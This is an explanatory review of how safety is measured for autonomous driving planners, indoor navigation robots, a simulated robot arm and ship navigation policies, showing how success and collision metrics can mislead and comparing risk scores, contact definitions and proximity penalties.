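| Measure | AUROC for collisions | Correlation with evasive action |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |
| Projected TTC | 0.685 | 0.274 |
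| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | −0.093 |
| GSSM | 0.567 | 0.070 |
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.363 |

Projected TTC assumes each vehicle keeps its current speed and rate of turn. GSSM learned normal spacing from human driving. RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a model that Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017, uses fixed assumptions about reaction times and braking to set a minimum safe distance. Singh and colleagues list its output as a yes-or-no rating. Luo and colleagues attribute its poor result to a safety envelope that is too conservative and doesn't account for the scene. Many runs that violate such an envelope end without a collision.

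FutureRisk ranks the colliding run higher in 79 of 100 pairs, and RSS in 53. On runs without a collision, however, RSS correlates more strongly with evasive action than FutureRisk does, though none of the correlations is strong.

The comparison with GSSM is less fair than it looks in the table, because FutureRisk had trained on DeepAccident clips and GSSM only on human driving. When Luo and colleagues tested both on 3,679 Bench2Drive clips that neither had trained on, FutureRisk scored 0.827 and GSSM 0.817. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so they checked whether the vehicles' outlines overlapped. FutureRisk's training target used the same check, which if anything should have helped it. Most of its lead over GSSM on DeepAccident may therefore come from familiarity with the data.

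The collision labels are themselves uncertain. In 286 of the DeepAccident runs labelled collision-free, the outlines overlap at some moment. The overlap check also misses some labelled collisions, including one in which contact came at the end of the four seconds.

Luo and colleagues retrained FutureRisk without the examples of critical events. Its AUROC for collisions rose from 0.793 to 0.821, but its correlation with evasive action in collision-free runs fell from 0.276 to 0.082. A developer who chose the version with the higher collision AUROC would have picked the one that was worse at ranking near misses.

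### Moving a path by two centimetres

Luo and colleagues also shifted the car's path sideways in one DeepAccident collision, in 55 steps from the original path to one six metres away. At about 2.15 metres, moving the path another 2 centimetres changed a TTC-type score from 1, full risk, to 0. FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 between neighbouring paths.

The jump is partly a result of how this version of TTC is defined. It measures the time until the vehicles' outlines overlap in the recording, without projecting anyone's movement, and is infinite if there is no overlap. That makes it in effect a collision detector, and a 2-centimetre shift can separate contact from a miss. Like any collision count, it doesn't show how close a near miss was.

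FutureRisk changed smoothly, but it moved by a total of only 0.19 over the whole range. The path six metres from the original therefore scored at most 0.19 lower than the collision, although Luo and colleagues describe that distance as ample clearance. A useful measure should change gradually near the point of contact but fall to a far lower value once the danger has gone.

### UniAD and VAD change places

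Luo and colleagues compared four published planners. AD-MLP uses no cameras and plans only from the car's own motion. TCP uses a single front camera, while UniAD and VAD use cameras all round the car. The tests used Bench2Drive clips of one type, in which an accident blocks the lane of a two-way road. TCP had 13 usable clips, and the others had 15 each.

This was not a full closed-loop test. The simulated car followed the planner's predicted path and continued at constant velocity where that path ended. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react.

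| | Rank by collision rate | Rank by average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 | 1 |
| AD-MLP | 2 | 2 |
| VAD | 3 | 4 (0.423) |
| UniAD | 4 | 3 (0.382) |

Luo and colleagues trace the reversal to a single clip. UniAD's car hits another road user after 0.6 seconds and gets a risk score of 0.962. VAD's car gets a higher score, 0.975, although it hits nobody within the four seconds. Its distance to one road user shrinks from 57.8 metres to 3.4. They give its closing speed as about 4 m/s, which must describe the end of the approach, since closing the gap that much in four seconds takes an average of 13.6 m/s.

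A collision count can hide danger like that in this clip, where a car 3.4 metres from another and closing at 4 m/s would reach it in under a second. No collision is counted because the clip ends first.

However, it explains less of the reversal than Luo and colleagues say. They report that the gap between the two average risk scores comes "almost entirely from one clip", because without it VAD's average drops to 0.383, close to UniAD's 0.382. But that comparison removes the clip only from VAD's average. Removing it from both lowers UniAD's average to about 0.341 and widens the gap slightly, from 0.041 to 0.043. This is expected, because the two planners' scores on the clip differ by only 0.013.

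The clip has more influence on the other ranking. UniAD collides in it while VAD has a clean run, which alone raises UniAD's collision rate by about 7 percentage points relative to VAD's. If UniAD had one more collision than VAD overall, this clip would account for VAD's entire lead.

Neither ranking can establish which of the two planners is safer. A difference of one collision in 15 clips could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap in risk scores. If the scores typically vary by 0.3 from clip to clip, chance alone would shift the difference between two averages of 15 by about 0.1, more than twice the gap. All the clips also show the same kind of situation, so even a clear result might not hold at a junction or on a motorway.

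Another reason not to treat the risk score as the correct answer here is that, on the decisive clip, it rates the run that hit someone as slightly safer than the run that hit nobody. A regulator is unlikely to accept that ranking. It might be defensible if VAD's car was about to have a much faster collision, but FutureRisk doesn't measure how severe a collision would be. The score may also overstate VAD's danger, because on a real road the planner would have made a new plan several times during those four seconds, and the other driver might have braked.

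The agreement on the two safest planners deserves as much suspicion as the disagreement on the other two. AD-MLP can't see the road, yet both rankings put it above two planners with cameras all round. On the full Bench2Drive benchmark it completes none of the routes successfully, according to the results in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026):

| | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency |
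|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 40.70 | 15% | 54 |
| AD-MLP | 18.05 | 0% | 48 |
| VAD | 42.35 | 15% | 158 |
| UniAD | 40.73 | 13% | 124 |

Efficiency is Bench2Drive's measure of speed. The two planners that are safest under both safety measures are also by far the slowest. Slow driving may explain their few collisions and low risk scores on short clips, which would be a milder form of the advantage a motionless car has. A fair comparison would report safety at similar speeds or per metre of progress.

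The full benchmark doesn't reliably rank UniAD and VAD either. Their driving scores are nearly equal, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a planner's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route scored 48.57 with the default controller.

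Luo and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem because the car follows each planner's own path. This difference in method also means that they and the benchmark tested different things under the same names. They tested UniAD's planned path, while the benchmark tested UniAD with a good deal of help.

### No right answer to check against

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that "fine-grained risk has no unique ground truth", so they had to test their score against indirect references. They could compare it with collisions, which can't be used to rank the collision-free runs, or with hard braking and swerving, which may be the right response to a hazard.

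Two reasonable safety measures can give opposite results when there is no right answer to check them against. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a safety filter to simulated cars that had learned to drive by trial and error. The filter replaces an action when it would bring the car too close to others. Collisions fell from 8.2 percent to 0.7 percent on average, and a measure of time spent dangerously close to other cars also fell sharply. But minimum distance shrank in all four driving tasks in the tests where the paper also reports it, for example from 13.9 to 11.5 on a highway. An evaluator who graded by minimum distance would have concluded that the filter made driving more dangerous.

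Unlike a road recording, a simulated clip can be rerun hundreds of times with small changes, such as another driver braking 0.2 seconds later or a slightly slippery road. Evaluators could then count how many reruns end in a collision. If 60 of 100 reruns of VAD's clean run ended in a crash, that would be much better evidence of a near miss than a risk score of 0.975. The evaluators would still have to decide which changes to try and how large to make them, but anyone could see and dispute those choices.

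The result would also depend on how the simulated road users behave. Montali and colleagues note that replayed road users never deviate from their route, which makes them seem far more aggressive than real drivers, while simple rule-based ones are too accommodating. Close calls would end in crashes too often with replayed traffic and too rarely with rule-based traffic.

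## Indoor navigation robots that reach the goal after hitting walls

Unlike the main driving benchmarks, the standard test for indoor robots that follow directions has no penalty for causing a collision, so a robot can drive into a wall, carry on and still get a full score. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents in scanned homes and found that 38.5 to 56.8 percent of successful runs, depending on the agent, included contact with a wall or furniture. The agent that reached its goal most often also had the highest share of successful runs with contact.

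### The task and its scores

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task. An agent controls a simulated robot in a 3D scan of a real building and receives directions such as "Go down the hall and turn left at the wooden desk." At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees, or stop. A typical route takes about 55 actions. In earlier versions of the task, agents jumped between fixed viewpoints, so they could not hit anything.

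Researchers usually report three scores:

- Success rate is the share of runs in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the floor.
- Success weighted by path length (SPL) multiplies each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, so detours lower it.
- A third score, nDTW, compares the agent's path with a reference route.

None of these measures depends on whether the robot touched anything. Researchers already knew collisions were common in this task, and *Safe-VLN* (2023) had sorted them into three types. Pham and colleagues' benchmark, VLN-SAFE, adds separate counts of contact for successful and failed runs.

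The main test used 1,839 runs in homes that the agents had not trained in. The agents use three designs. Seq2Seq and CMA are small networks from the 2020 paper. StreamVLN and OmniNav are large vision-language models that output movements. ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a map of reachable places as they go and choose one to head for.

### Sliding and blocking

The simulator, Habitat, maps the floor area where the robot's body fits and keeps the robot inside it. By default, when a forward step would end outside that area, Habitat moves the robot to a nearby point inside it, so the robot slides along the obstacle. With sliding off, Habitat rejects the step and the robot stays roughly where it was.

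Suppose a robot is touching a wall and tries to drive 25 cm into it at a 30-degree angle. With sliding, it moves 25 × cos 30° ≈ 22 cm along the wall, nearly a full step. With blocking, it doesn't move and its camera view stays the same, so it may well choose the same step again.

Simulator designers took sliding from game engines, where it makes a player's movement smoother, according to *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020). In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues showed that sliding distorts research results. They tested nine navigation models on a real robot in a lab and on a simulated robot in a 3D scan of the same lab. Nearly every model did well in simulation with sliding on. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 with sliding on, compared with 0.844 with it off. Some agents had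 learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, which failed in the lab because the real robot stopped on contact.

Researchers then turned sliding off for some related tasks. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found that most of the code they checked for these tasks had sliding turned off. One exception was a design that succeeded in 83.6 percent of runs with sliding and 31.7 percent without it.

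Direction-following research is less consistent about sliding. *ETPNav* (2023), the paper that introduced one of the six agents, says that R2R-CE, the set of routes in Pham and colleagues' main test, allows sliding, while RxR-CE, a harder set, forbids it. Only three of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed stated which setting they used.

### The most successful agent drops to fourth

A clean success is a run that reaches the goal without any contact. OmniNav reaches the goal in 67.5 percent of runs but makes contact in 56.8 percent of those successes, so its clean successes are 67.5 × (1 − 0.568) = 29.2 percent of all runs.

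| | Success, sliding | Successes with contact | Clean successes, of all runs | Success, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

OmniNav ranks first on success but fourth on clean success, behind ETP-R1, StreamVLN and ETPNav. The evidence for its drop in rank is stronger than the evidence for its lead. OmniNav leads on success by 2.9 points, and if the runs are independent, two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large about one time in 16. On clean success it trails ETP-R1 by 8.5 points, a gap far too large to be chance. StreamVLN and ETPNav differ by only about seven clean runs.

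Some of OmniNav's collisions may come from the test itself. *OmniNav* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that outputs precise positions and headings, but Pham and colleagues converted these into 25 cm steps and fixed turns. Rounding a heading to the nearest 15 degrees can put it off by up to 7.5 degrees, which shifts the simulated robot, itself 20 cm wide, up to 13 cm sideways for every metre it drives.

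In successful runs, the first contact typically came 32 to 46 percent of the way through, and ETP-R1's successful runs with contact averaged five contact steps. A total collision count would largely hide these contacts, because failed runs accounted for 58 to 99 percent of contact steps, depending on the agent. On RxR-CE, where routes are longer and the robot is wider, 79 percent of ETP-R1's successes included contact when Pham and colleagues allowed sliding.

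### What happens when contact blocks the robot

With sliding off, success on the main test fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav lost the most and dropped from first to third. A separate study, *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), changed the same setting. StreamVLN's success fell by a similar amount in both studies, from 57.1 to 30.3 percent in He and colleagues' and from 56.0 to 27.7 percent in Pham and colleagues'. Two other agents in He and colleagues' study lost 14 and 33 points.

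Between 44 and 91 percent of the successes with contact failed when rerun with blocking, compared with 11 to 42 percent of clean successes. The rate for clean successes is surprisingly high, because a run that touches nothing should go the same way under both settings. These failures presumably reflect randomness in the agents or the software. If so, some of the runs with contact would have failed on a rerun even without blocking, and a single clean success is weak evidence of a wide safety margin.

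The share of successes with contact can mislead, because it can fall while contact becomes more common. With blocking, it fell for five of the six agents. For StreamVLN, it fell from 38.5 to 17.6 percent. Yet the average share of a run's actions that ended in contact rose from 4–8 percent to 14–62 percent. Many of the runs with contact now failed, so they no longer counted among the successes.

Blocking also makes the results depend on what an agent does after it gets stuck. ETPNav has a routine that tries other headings after a blocked step. On RxR-CE without sliding, *ETPNav* reports a success rate of 54.8 percent with the routine and 22.6 percent without it. Pham and colleagues switched the routine off and measured 23.4 percent on a subset of the same routes. Their figures for ETPNav with blocking therefore understate how well the complete system performs.

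### Two definitions of contact

VLN-SAFE uses Habitat's own contact flag, which compares how far the robot moved with how far it tried to move, in metres:

contact if (distance moved)² + 0.00001 < (distance attempted)²

A 25 cm step triggers the flag if an obstacle shortens it by more than about 0.02 mm. A robot already touching a flat wall triggers the flag by steering one degree into the wall.

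Some researchers instead infer contact when a robot tries to move forward but stays in place. Pham and colleagues reproduced this method with a movement threshold of 0.1 mm. It works poorly with sliding because the robot keeps moving, so it would count the robot that slid 22 cm along the wall as contact-free. In the main test, the method missed 77.7 to 87.6 percent of the runs in which Habitat had flagged contact. It detected contact in only 6.4 percent of ETP-R1's successes, compared with 41.7 percent for Habitat's flag.

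The movement test is still useful for detecting a stuck robot, which Habitat's flag can't distinguish from one scraping past an obstacle. But if a paper reports a low collision rate without defining a collision, its robot could be avoiding obstacles or sliding along them.

### Which signals foresaw contact

Pham and colleagues also tested what could predict contact within the next three actions, with blocking on. They compared three sources:

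- **Depth.** Depth cameras measure how much room the next forward step would leave.
- **Movement history.** The robot's own position record shows whether an earlier forward step from the same spot and heading got nowhere.
- **The agent's scores.** Most of the agents score their options, and a close contest between options might indicate uncertainty.

On the main test, depth had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and movement history 0.86 to 0.98, where 0.5 is random guessing. The agents' own scores had AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.67. A score with an AUROC below 0.5 can still be informative if its prediction is reversed, but whether it needed reversing varied from agent to agent.

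Movement history did well mainly because stuck robots repeat the same failed moves. In ETP-R1's runs, all 28,428 forward steps it flagged ended in contact. But it can't predict the first contact at a new spot, because it relies on an earlier failed step there. At spots where the robot had not yet got stuck, depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85, while the agents' scores reached at most 0.65.

Choosing the agent's second-highest-rated option would rarely have helped, because only 0.4 to 4 percent of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the agent rated nearly as highly. Pham and colleagues examined only the agents' outputs, so the agents may still represent the danger internally.

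### A simple guard

Pham and colleagues used depth and movement history to build a guard that sits between the agent and the robot. It requires no retraining and works as follows:

1. Before each forward step, the guard checks whether the same step has failed before and whether it would bring the robot within 5 cm of an obstacle.
2. If either is true, it cancels the step and looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that gives a clear path.
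3. It makes that turn, tries one step forward and returns control to the agent. If it finds no clear path, it only turns.

The guard stops acting on depth warnings for a while after three in a row, and for the rest of the run after 12, to avoid trapping the robot in a tight space.

With blocking, the guard removed 62 to 98 percent of contact steps for the five agents tested and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. OmniNav improved the most, from 31.4 to 60.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from freeing stuck robots. For ETPNav on RxR-CE, the guard raised success from 23.4 to 49.7 percent, but that agent's own retry routine achieves a similar gain.

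With sliding, the guard changed success rates by less than one percentage point in either direction, a difference that could be due to chance. But ETP-R1's clean successes rose from 37.7 to 50.1 percent of runs, and the other three agents also improved. A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the guard had no effect.

The same problem appears when the guard's two checks work separately. These are ETP-R1's results with blocking:

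| | Success | Clean successes | Contact steps per run | Contact events per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 | 2.60 |
| Full guard | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 | 2.65 |
| Movement history only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 | 3.51 |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 | 2.05 |
| Perfect knowledge of obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The gain in success comes from movement history, while the depth check increases the number of successes without collisions. A developer who looked only at success might conclude that the depth check is useless and remove it to save on sensors.

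With a margin of 10 cm instead of 5, success rose to 59.1 percent and clean successes to 47.0 percent. The last row of the table shows that almost every success could be clean with perfect knowledge of obstacles.

These results partly support the argument that a test of direction-following can allow sliding and ignore contact because a real robot would have a separate system to steer it around obstacles. With the guard, the agents recovered 49 to 81 percent of the success they had lost when sliding was turned off. But sliding is a poor substitute for such a system because it helps the robot only after contact, and the contact does not lower the robot's score. The guard also needs depth cameras all round the robot and an accurate record of its position, and Pham and colleagues have not tried it on a physical robot.

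### Fewer contact steps, more contact events

A contact step is one forward action that an obstacle cuts short. A contact event is an unbroken series of one or more contact steps. A robot that pushes against a table 40 times in a row has 40 contact steps but one event. If the guard instead turns the robot away after the first push, and the robot then bumps a chair, turns again and touches a wall, it has three contact steps and three events.

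With the blocking guard, OmniNav's contact steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per run, but its contact events rose from 3.4 to 6.3, so the average event shortened from 5.6 steps to 1.1. CMA's average event shortened even more, from about 83 steps to 1.1. StreamVLN had both fewer contact steps and fewer events.

Pham and colleagues found that 51 to 71 percent of the remaining events came within 12 actions of another event, often as the robot moved around a single obstacle. When they merged these nearby events, every agent had fewer events with the guard than without it.

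Contact steps are the better measure when the danger is an overheated motor or a robot blocking a corridor, while contact events are better when each new impact could knock something over. By the event count, the guard made OmniNav worse, unless nearby bumps are counted as one event.

### What the contact flag leaves out

Habitat's flag doesn't record force, speed, damage or what the robot touched. Brushing a curtain counts the same as driving into a glass cabinet. The simulated homes contain no moving people or pets, so these results don't show whether a robot would stop for one.

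The consequences of contact also depend on the robot's body. A bump that only stops a wheeled robot could topple one on legs. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested similar agents on a simulated humanoid with realistic physics. A version of CMA fell over in 15 percent of runs in unfamiliar homes, even though the researchers had removed all routes with stairs. Some of those falls may have had nothing to do with obstacles.

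Blocking is not fully realistic either because, as He and colleagues point out, it leaves out slipping, surfaces that give way and contact from which a robot can recover. They also tested a real four-legged robot and counted a run as a success only if the robot reached the goal without touching anything. Their baseline agent succeeded in 16 of 20 runs in a hallway, 11 of 20 in a bedroom and 6 of 20 between rooms. The score doesn't separate failed runs with contact from those in which the robot got lost.

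Reaching the goal without hitting anything doesn't show how much room the robot left. VLN-SAFE can also record the smallest clearance and the time spent close to surfaces, but Pham and colleagues' main comparisons use only contact. Small clearances would not be surprising, since training such as the fine-tuning in *ETP-R1* (2025) rewards efficient paths to the goal, and the shortest path around a corner passes right beside it.

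## A robot arm trained to avoid collisions that keeps almost no margin

A robot that passes close to obstacles may be doing what its training rewarded. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars without touching them. It succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs but typically passed within a centimetre of a pillar. When Hao increased the pillars' radius by 2.5 cm, fewer than one run in ten reached the goal without a collision. Adding one term to the training signal widened the gap to almost 5 cm and prevented nearly all of those collisions.

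### Reward, cost and a limit on the average

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from the reward, a number it receives after every step. Training adjusts the policy to increase its total reward over a run. Constrained reinforcement learning, a common approach to safety, adds a second number, the cost, and sets the problem as

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

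where the developer chooses the limit d.

Researchers often test these methods on simulated tasks descended from OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its Goal task, a robot has to reach a target area without running into hazards. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) describes the cost as 1 at any step that violates the safety constraint and 0 otherwise. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses a version in which the robot must arrive as quickly as possible and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, applies the same 1-or-0 rule to speed limits.

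The newer *CRAX* (2026) still assigns a cost of 1 for hitting a solid obstacle and 0 otherwise. Some of its other costs grow as a robot goes deeper into a hazardous region, but they are zero whether the robot is a millimetre or a metre outside the region.

The limit applies to an average, so policies that behave very differently can meet it. If the limit is one step of contact per run, a policy may touch an obstacle for one step in every run, or for ten steps in one run out of ten. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that such constraints can also permit violations early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

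Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy also uses up the whole limit whenever the policy that would earn the most reward without a limit exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 1, a cautious policy earns 10 at a cost of 0.5, and the unrestricted best policy earns 14 at a cost of 4.5. A developer who uses the unrestricted policy in one run out of eight and the cautious policy in the rest gets an average cost of exactly 1 and an average reward of 10.5. The cautious policy was therefore not the best one within the limit, and the same kind of mixing improves on any policy that stays below the limit.

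In practice, training often stops short of this optimum. Fan, Zhu and colleagues treat that as a shortcoming and propose an algorithm that raises a policy's cost whenever the cost is below the limit. Raising it makes sense if the cost measures something tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a motor, but less sense if each unit is a collision.

Being well under the cost limit also doesn't mean that the robot keeps its distance from obstacles. A policy that never collides has a cost of zero, however close it comes to them. Lowering the limit can reduce how often the robot hits things, but doesn't require it to stay further away.

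### Why a collision penalty leaves no margin

Hao argues that a penalty for collisions alone pushes a policy towards the surface of the obstacle:

1. Outside the obstacle the penalty is zero at every distance, so a wide pass earns no more than a narrow one.
2. Each step has a small cost, so a shorter path earns more in total.
3. When an obstacle blocks the direct route, the shortest way around it stays closest to it.
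4. The best collision-free path therefore touches the surface.

Suppose a gripper has to travel between two points on opposite sides of a round pillar, each 200 mm from its centre. The pillar has a radius of 30 mm. If the gripper keeps a distance R from the centre and D is 200 mm, the shortest path consists of two straight lines and an arc:

length = 2√(D² − R²) + 2R · arcsin(R/D)

| Clearance from the surface | Path length | Collision penalty |
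|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 404.5 mm | 0 |
| 10 mm | 408.0 mm | 0 |
| 20 mm | 412.6 mm | 0 |
| 50 mm | 432.4 mm | 0 |

Grazing the pillar instead of keeping 50 mm away shortens the path by only 28 mm. But the reward includes no penalty for passing close, so training favours the shorter path. If the collision penalty is low enough, the straight line through the pillar may score even higher.

The argument applies to an ideal optimum, and real training is noisier. If a policy's movements vary a little, a path along the surface sometimes ends in contact, so training tends to push the policy slightly further out. The resulting margin suits the variation present in training but may be too small for other conditions.

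### Two pillars of unseen size

Hao tested this on a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm. The arm had to bring its gripper to a goal behind two pillars that blocked every direct route. The policy received the gripper's position and velocity and the goal's location, but no information about the pillars. It could still learn roughly where they were, because they stood in the same places in every run, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm.

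The pillars had a radius of 30 mm during training. Hao tested the trained policies on pillars with radii of up to 55 mm. A policy's results can depend on the random numbers used in training, so Hao trained 30 policies with each reward, using a different random seed for each, and tested every policy on 50 goals.

Both rewards encouraged progress towards the goal and charged 0.05 per step and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. One also included a penalty for being near a pillar:

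penalty = 1.5 × ((80 − clearance) / 80)²

Clearance here is the horizontal distance to the pillar's surface in millimetres. The penalty is zero beyond 80 mm and stops growing once the gripper is inside the pillar. Roboticists call such a function an artificial potential field, because it acts like a hill around each obstacle. The penalty per step is 1.16 at a clearance of 9.6 mm and 0.24 at 47.9 mm. Training now favours a longer path, as long as the reduction in penalty outweighs the loss from going further around.

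At the training radius, the arm's minimum clearance averaged 47.9 mm with the proximity penalty and 9.6 mm without it. The table shows how often the arm reached its goal without touching a pillar, which Hao calls safe success, and how much clearance it kept on average as the pillars grew.

| Pillar radius | Safe success with the penalty | Safe success without it | Clearance with it | Clearance without it |
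|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 94.3% | 92.5% | 47.9 mm | 9.6 mm |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% | 42.9 mm | 4.6 mm |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% | 37.9 mm | −0.4 mm |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 22.8% | 32.9 mm | −5.4 mm |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% | 27.9 mm | −10.4 mm |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% | 22.9 mm | −15.4 mm |

The arm had no information about the size of the pillars, so it followed the same path whatever their radius. Each extra millimetre of radius therefore removed a millimetre of clearance. Increasing the radius by 25 mm reduces a 47.9 mm gap to 22.9 mm, but it exceeds a 9.6 mm gap and puts the average path inside the pillar. Some runs failed after smaller increases and others withstood larger ones, because clearance varied between goals and policies.

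At the training radius, the difference in safe success between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Two other learning algorithms gave more misleading results. With one of them, TD3, the policies trained without the proximity penalty had 100 percent safe success at the training radius, compared with 88.7 percent for those trained with it. At the largest radius, the rates were 5.1 percent without the penalty and 85.5 percent with it. A developer who compared only successes and collisions under training conditions would have picked the policies trained without the penalty, which had only 8.3 mm of clearance.

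The success rate was even less useful, because the simulated pillars are not solid and the arm can pass through one and still reach its goal. The rate stayed near 100 percent even when a policy collided in 80 percent of its runs. Similarly, the indoor robots that Pham and colleagues tested reached their goals after sliding along walls.

### Larger penalties and visible pillars

As an alternative to the proximity penalty, Hao raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, training ten policies at each of the two higher values. The average clearance was 9.9 mm with a penalty of 5 and 17.3 mm with a penalty of 10. At the largest radius, only one of the ten policies trained with a penalty of 5 and two of the ten trained with a penalty of 10 still had a safe success rate of at least 50 percent. All 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty did.

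A larger penalty lowers the arm's reward for contact, but it doesn't make a wide pass score any better than a narrow one. Raising the penalty to 10, the highest level Hao tested, cut collisions at the training radius from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. An even larger penalty might produce a reliable margin, but it might also train the arm not to reach for the goal at all.

Giving the policy information about the pillars did not solve the problem either. Hao retrained 20 policies of each kind, adding the distance to each pillar as an input. Policies trained without the proximity penalty collided in 13.5 percent of runs at the training radius and 83.1 percent at the largest radius, while those trained with it collided in at most 1.2 percent. Better sensors therefore don't guarantee a wider margin if the reward doesn't favor one. Hao did not test visible pillars with a higher collision penalty, so the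 low penalty may also have contributed.

### What the margin costs

The wider path was about 19 percent longer, at 0.57 metres instead of 0.48. At the training radius, the arm also failed to reach the goal in 5.7 percent of runs, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area. Policies without the proximity penalty reached those goals almost every time.

The margin depends on settings the developer chooses. When Hao halved the weight of the proximity penalty, the clearance fell to 25.0 mm. The pillars later grew by exactly that amount, and the arm collided in 43 percent of runs at the largest pillar radius. Doubling the weight raised the clearance to 67.8 mm, but three of ten policies never learned to reach the goal.

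The margin is also fixed. A conventional planner that received each pillar's position and size stayed about 49 mm away at every pillar radius and never collided. It reached 90 percent of the goals, but its paths were more than twice as long as the learned controller's.

A fixed distance would suit a car even less, because stopping takes longer at higher speeds. For highway driving, Yan, Cui and colleagues build the reward around a safe distance, the gap a car needs to avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally well, and the following driver takes one second to react, that gap is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 30 metres at 30 m/s.

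Hao tested one simulated task in which only the gripper could collide. The experiments didn't include constrained reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much margin those methods would leave. A cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise would probably leave little, given the argument about flat penalties. A cost of 1 for coming within 50 mm of a pillar should leave more, because a policy that grazes the edge of that zone is still 50 mm away. Hao also didn't use the standard technique of varying the pillars' size during training, which would reward staying further away.

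### Ships that arrive but collide on the way

A proximity penalty doesn't always produce a safe margin. In *JAXNAVISIM*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built a navigation benchmark from position reports that ships broadcast in the Singapore Strait. A policy steers a cargo ship or tanker every ten seconds, while nearby ships repeat their recorded movements. The ship succeeds if it comes within 100 metres of its destination in time, and it collides if its hull overlaps another ship's.

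The researchers first trained a policy to imitate the recorded ships, then used reinforcement learning to improve on it. ReinFlow practises in the simulator, and QC-FQL learns from recorded voyages labelled with rewards. These are the results in two groups of anchorages, AEW and AESPA:

| | Arrived, AEW | Collided, AEW | Arrived, AESPA | Collided, AESPA | Median closest approach, AESPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
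| Imitation only | 89.4% | 20.4% | 93.1% | 45.1% | 8.5 m |
| ReinFlow | 92.5% | 21.3% | 94.8% | 46.4% | 6.5 m |
| QC-FQL | 92.0% | 20.3% | 96.2% | 44.6% | 9.4 m |
| Imitation with safety layer | 89.6% | 1.1% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 31.6 m |

Across all four anchorage groups, the two learning methods raised arrivals by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who tracked only arrivals. But their collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the rates for imitation.

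The reward already included a penalty for coming too close, with a margin of at least 50 metres that widened when ships approached each other quickly. But a ship earned 200 points for arriving and lost 20 for each step in collision, while the proximity penalty for a step at the point of contact was only about 1 point. In Hao's experiment, the penalty for a step at the pillar's surface was nearly a third of the bonus for reaching the goal, compared with half a percent for the ships. A proximity penalty that small may have had little influence on the route.

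Another possible reason is that both methods keep the new policy close to the imitation policy, which already collided often. However, PPO, a third method without that restriction, collided more often than imitation in a test on a shipping lane where the policy steered every ship. PPO reached 99.5 percent of destinations and collided in 56 percent of runs, compared with 94.4 and 11 percent for imitation. The balance of the reward is therefore probably part of the problem, although the researchers did not test other weights.

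The safety layer in the last row works without retraining. It predicts where nearby ships will be if they hold their course and speed, and checks whether the policy's plan would bring the hulls into contact. If so, it usually substitutes the slower or different course that makes the most progress without contact. This cut collisions by more than 90 percent in every anchorage group and hardly affected arrivals in most of them.

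But the layer's test is itself pass or fail, so it still allows close passes. In AESPA, half of the runs came within 31.6 metres of another hull but only 3.4 percent ended in a collision, so nearly half of all runs came that close without contact. The recorded ships had a median closest approach of 76 metres on the same journeys.

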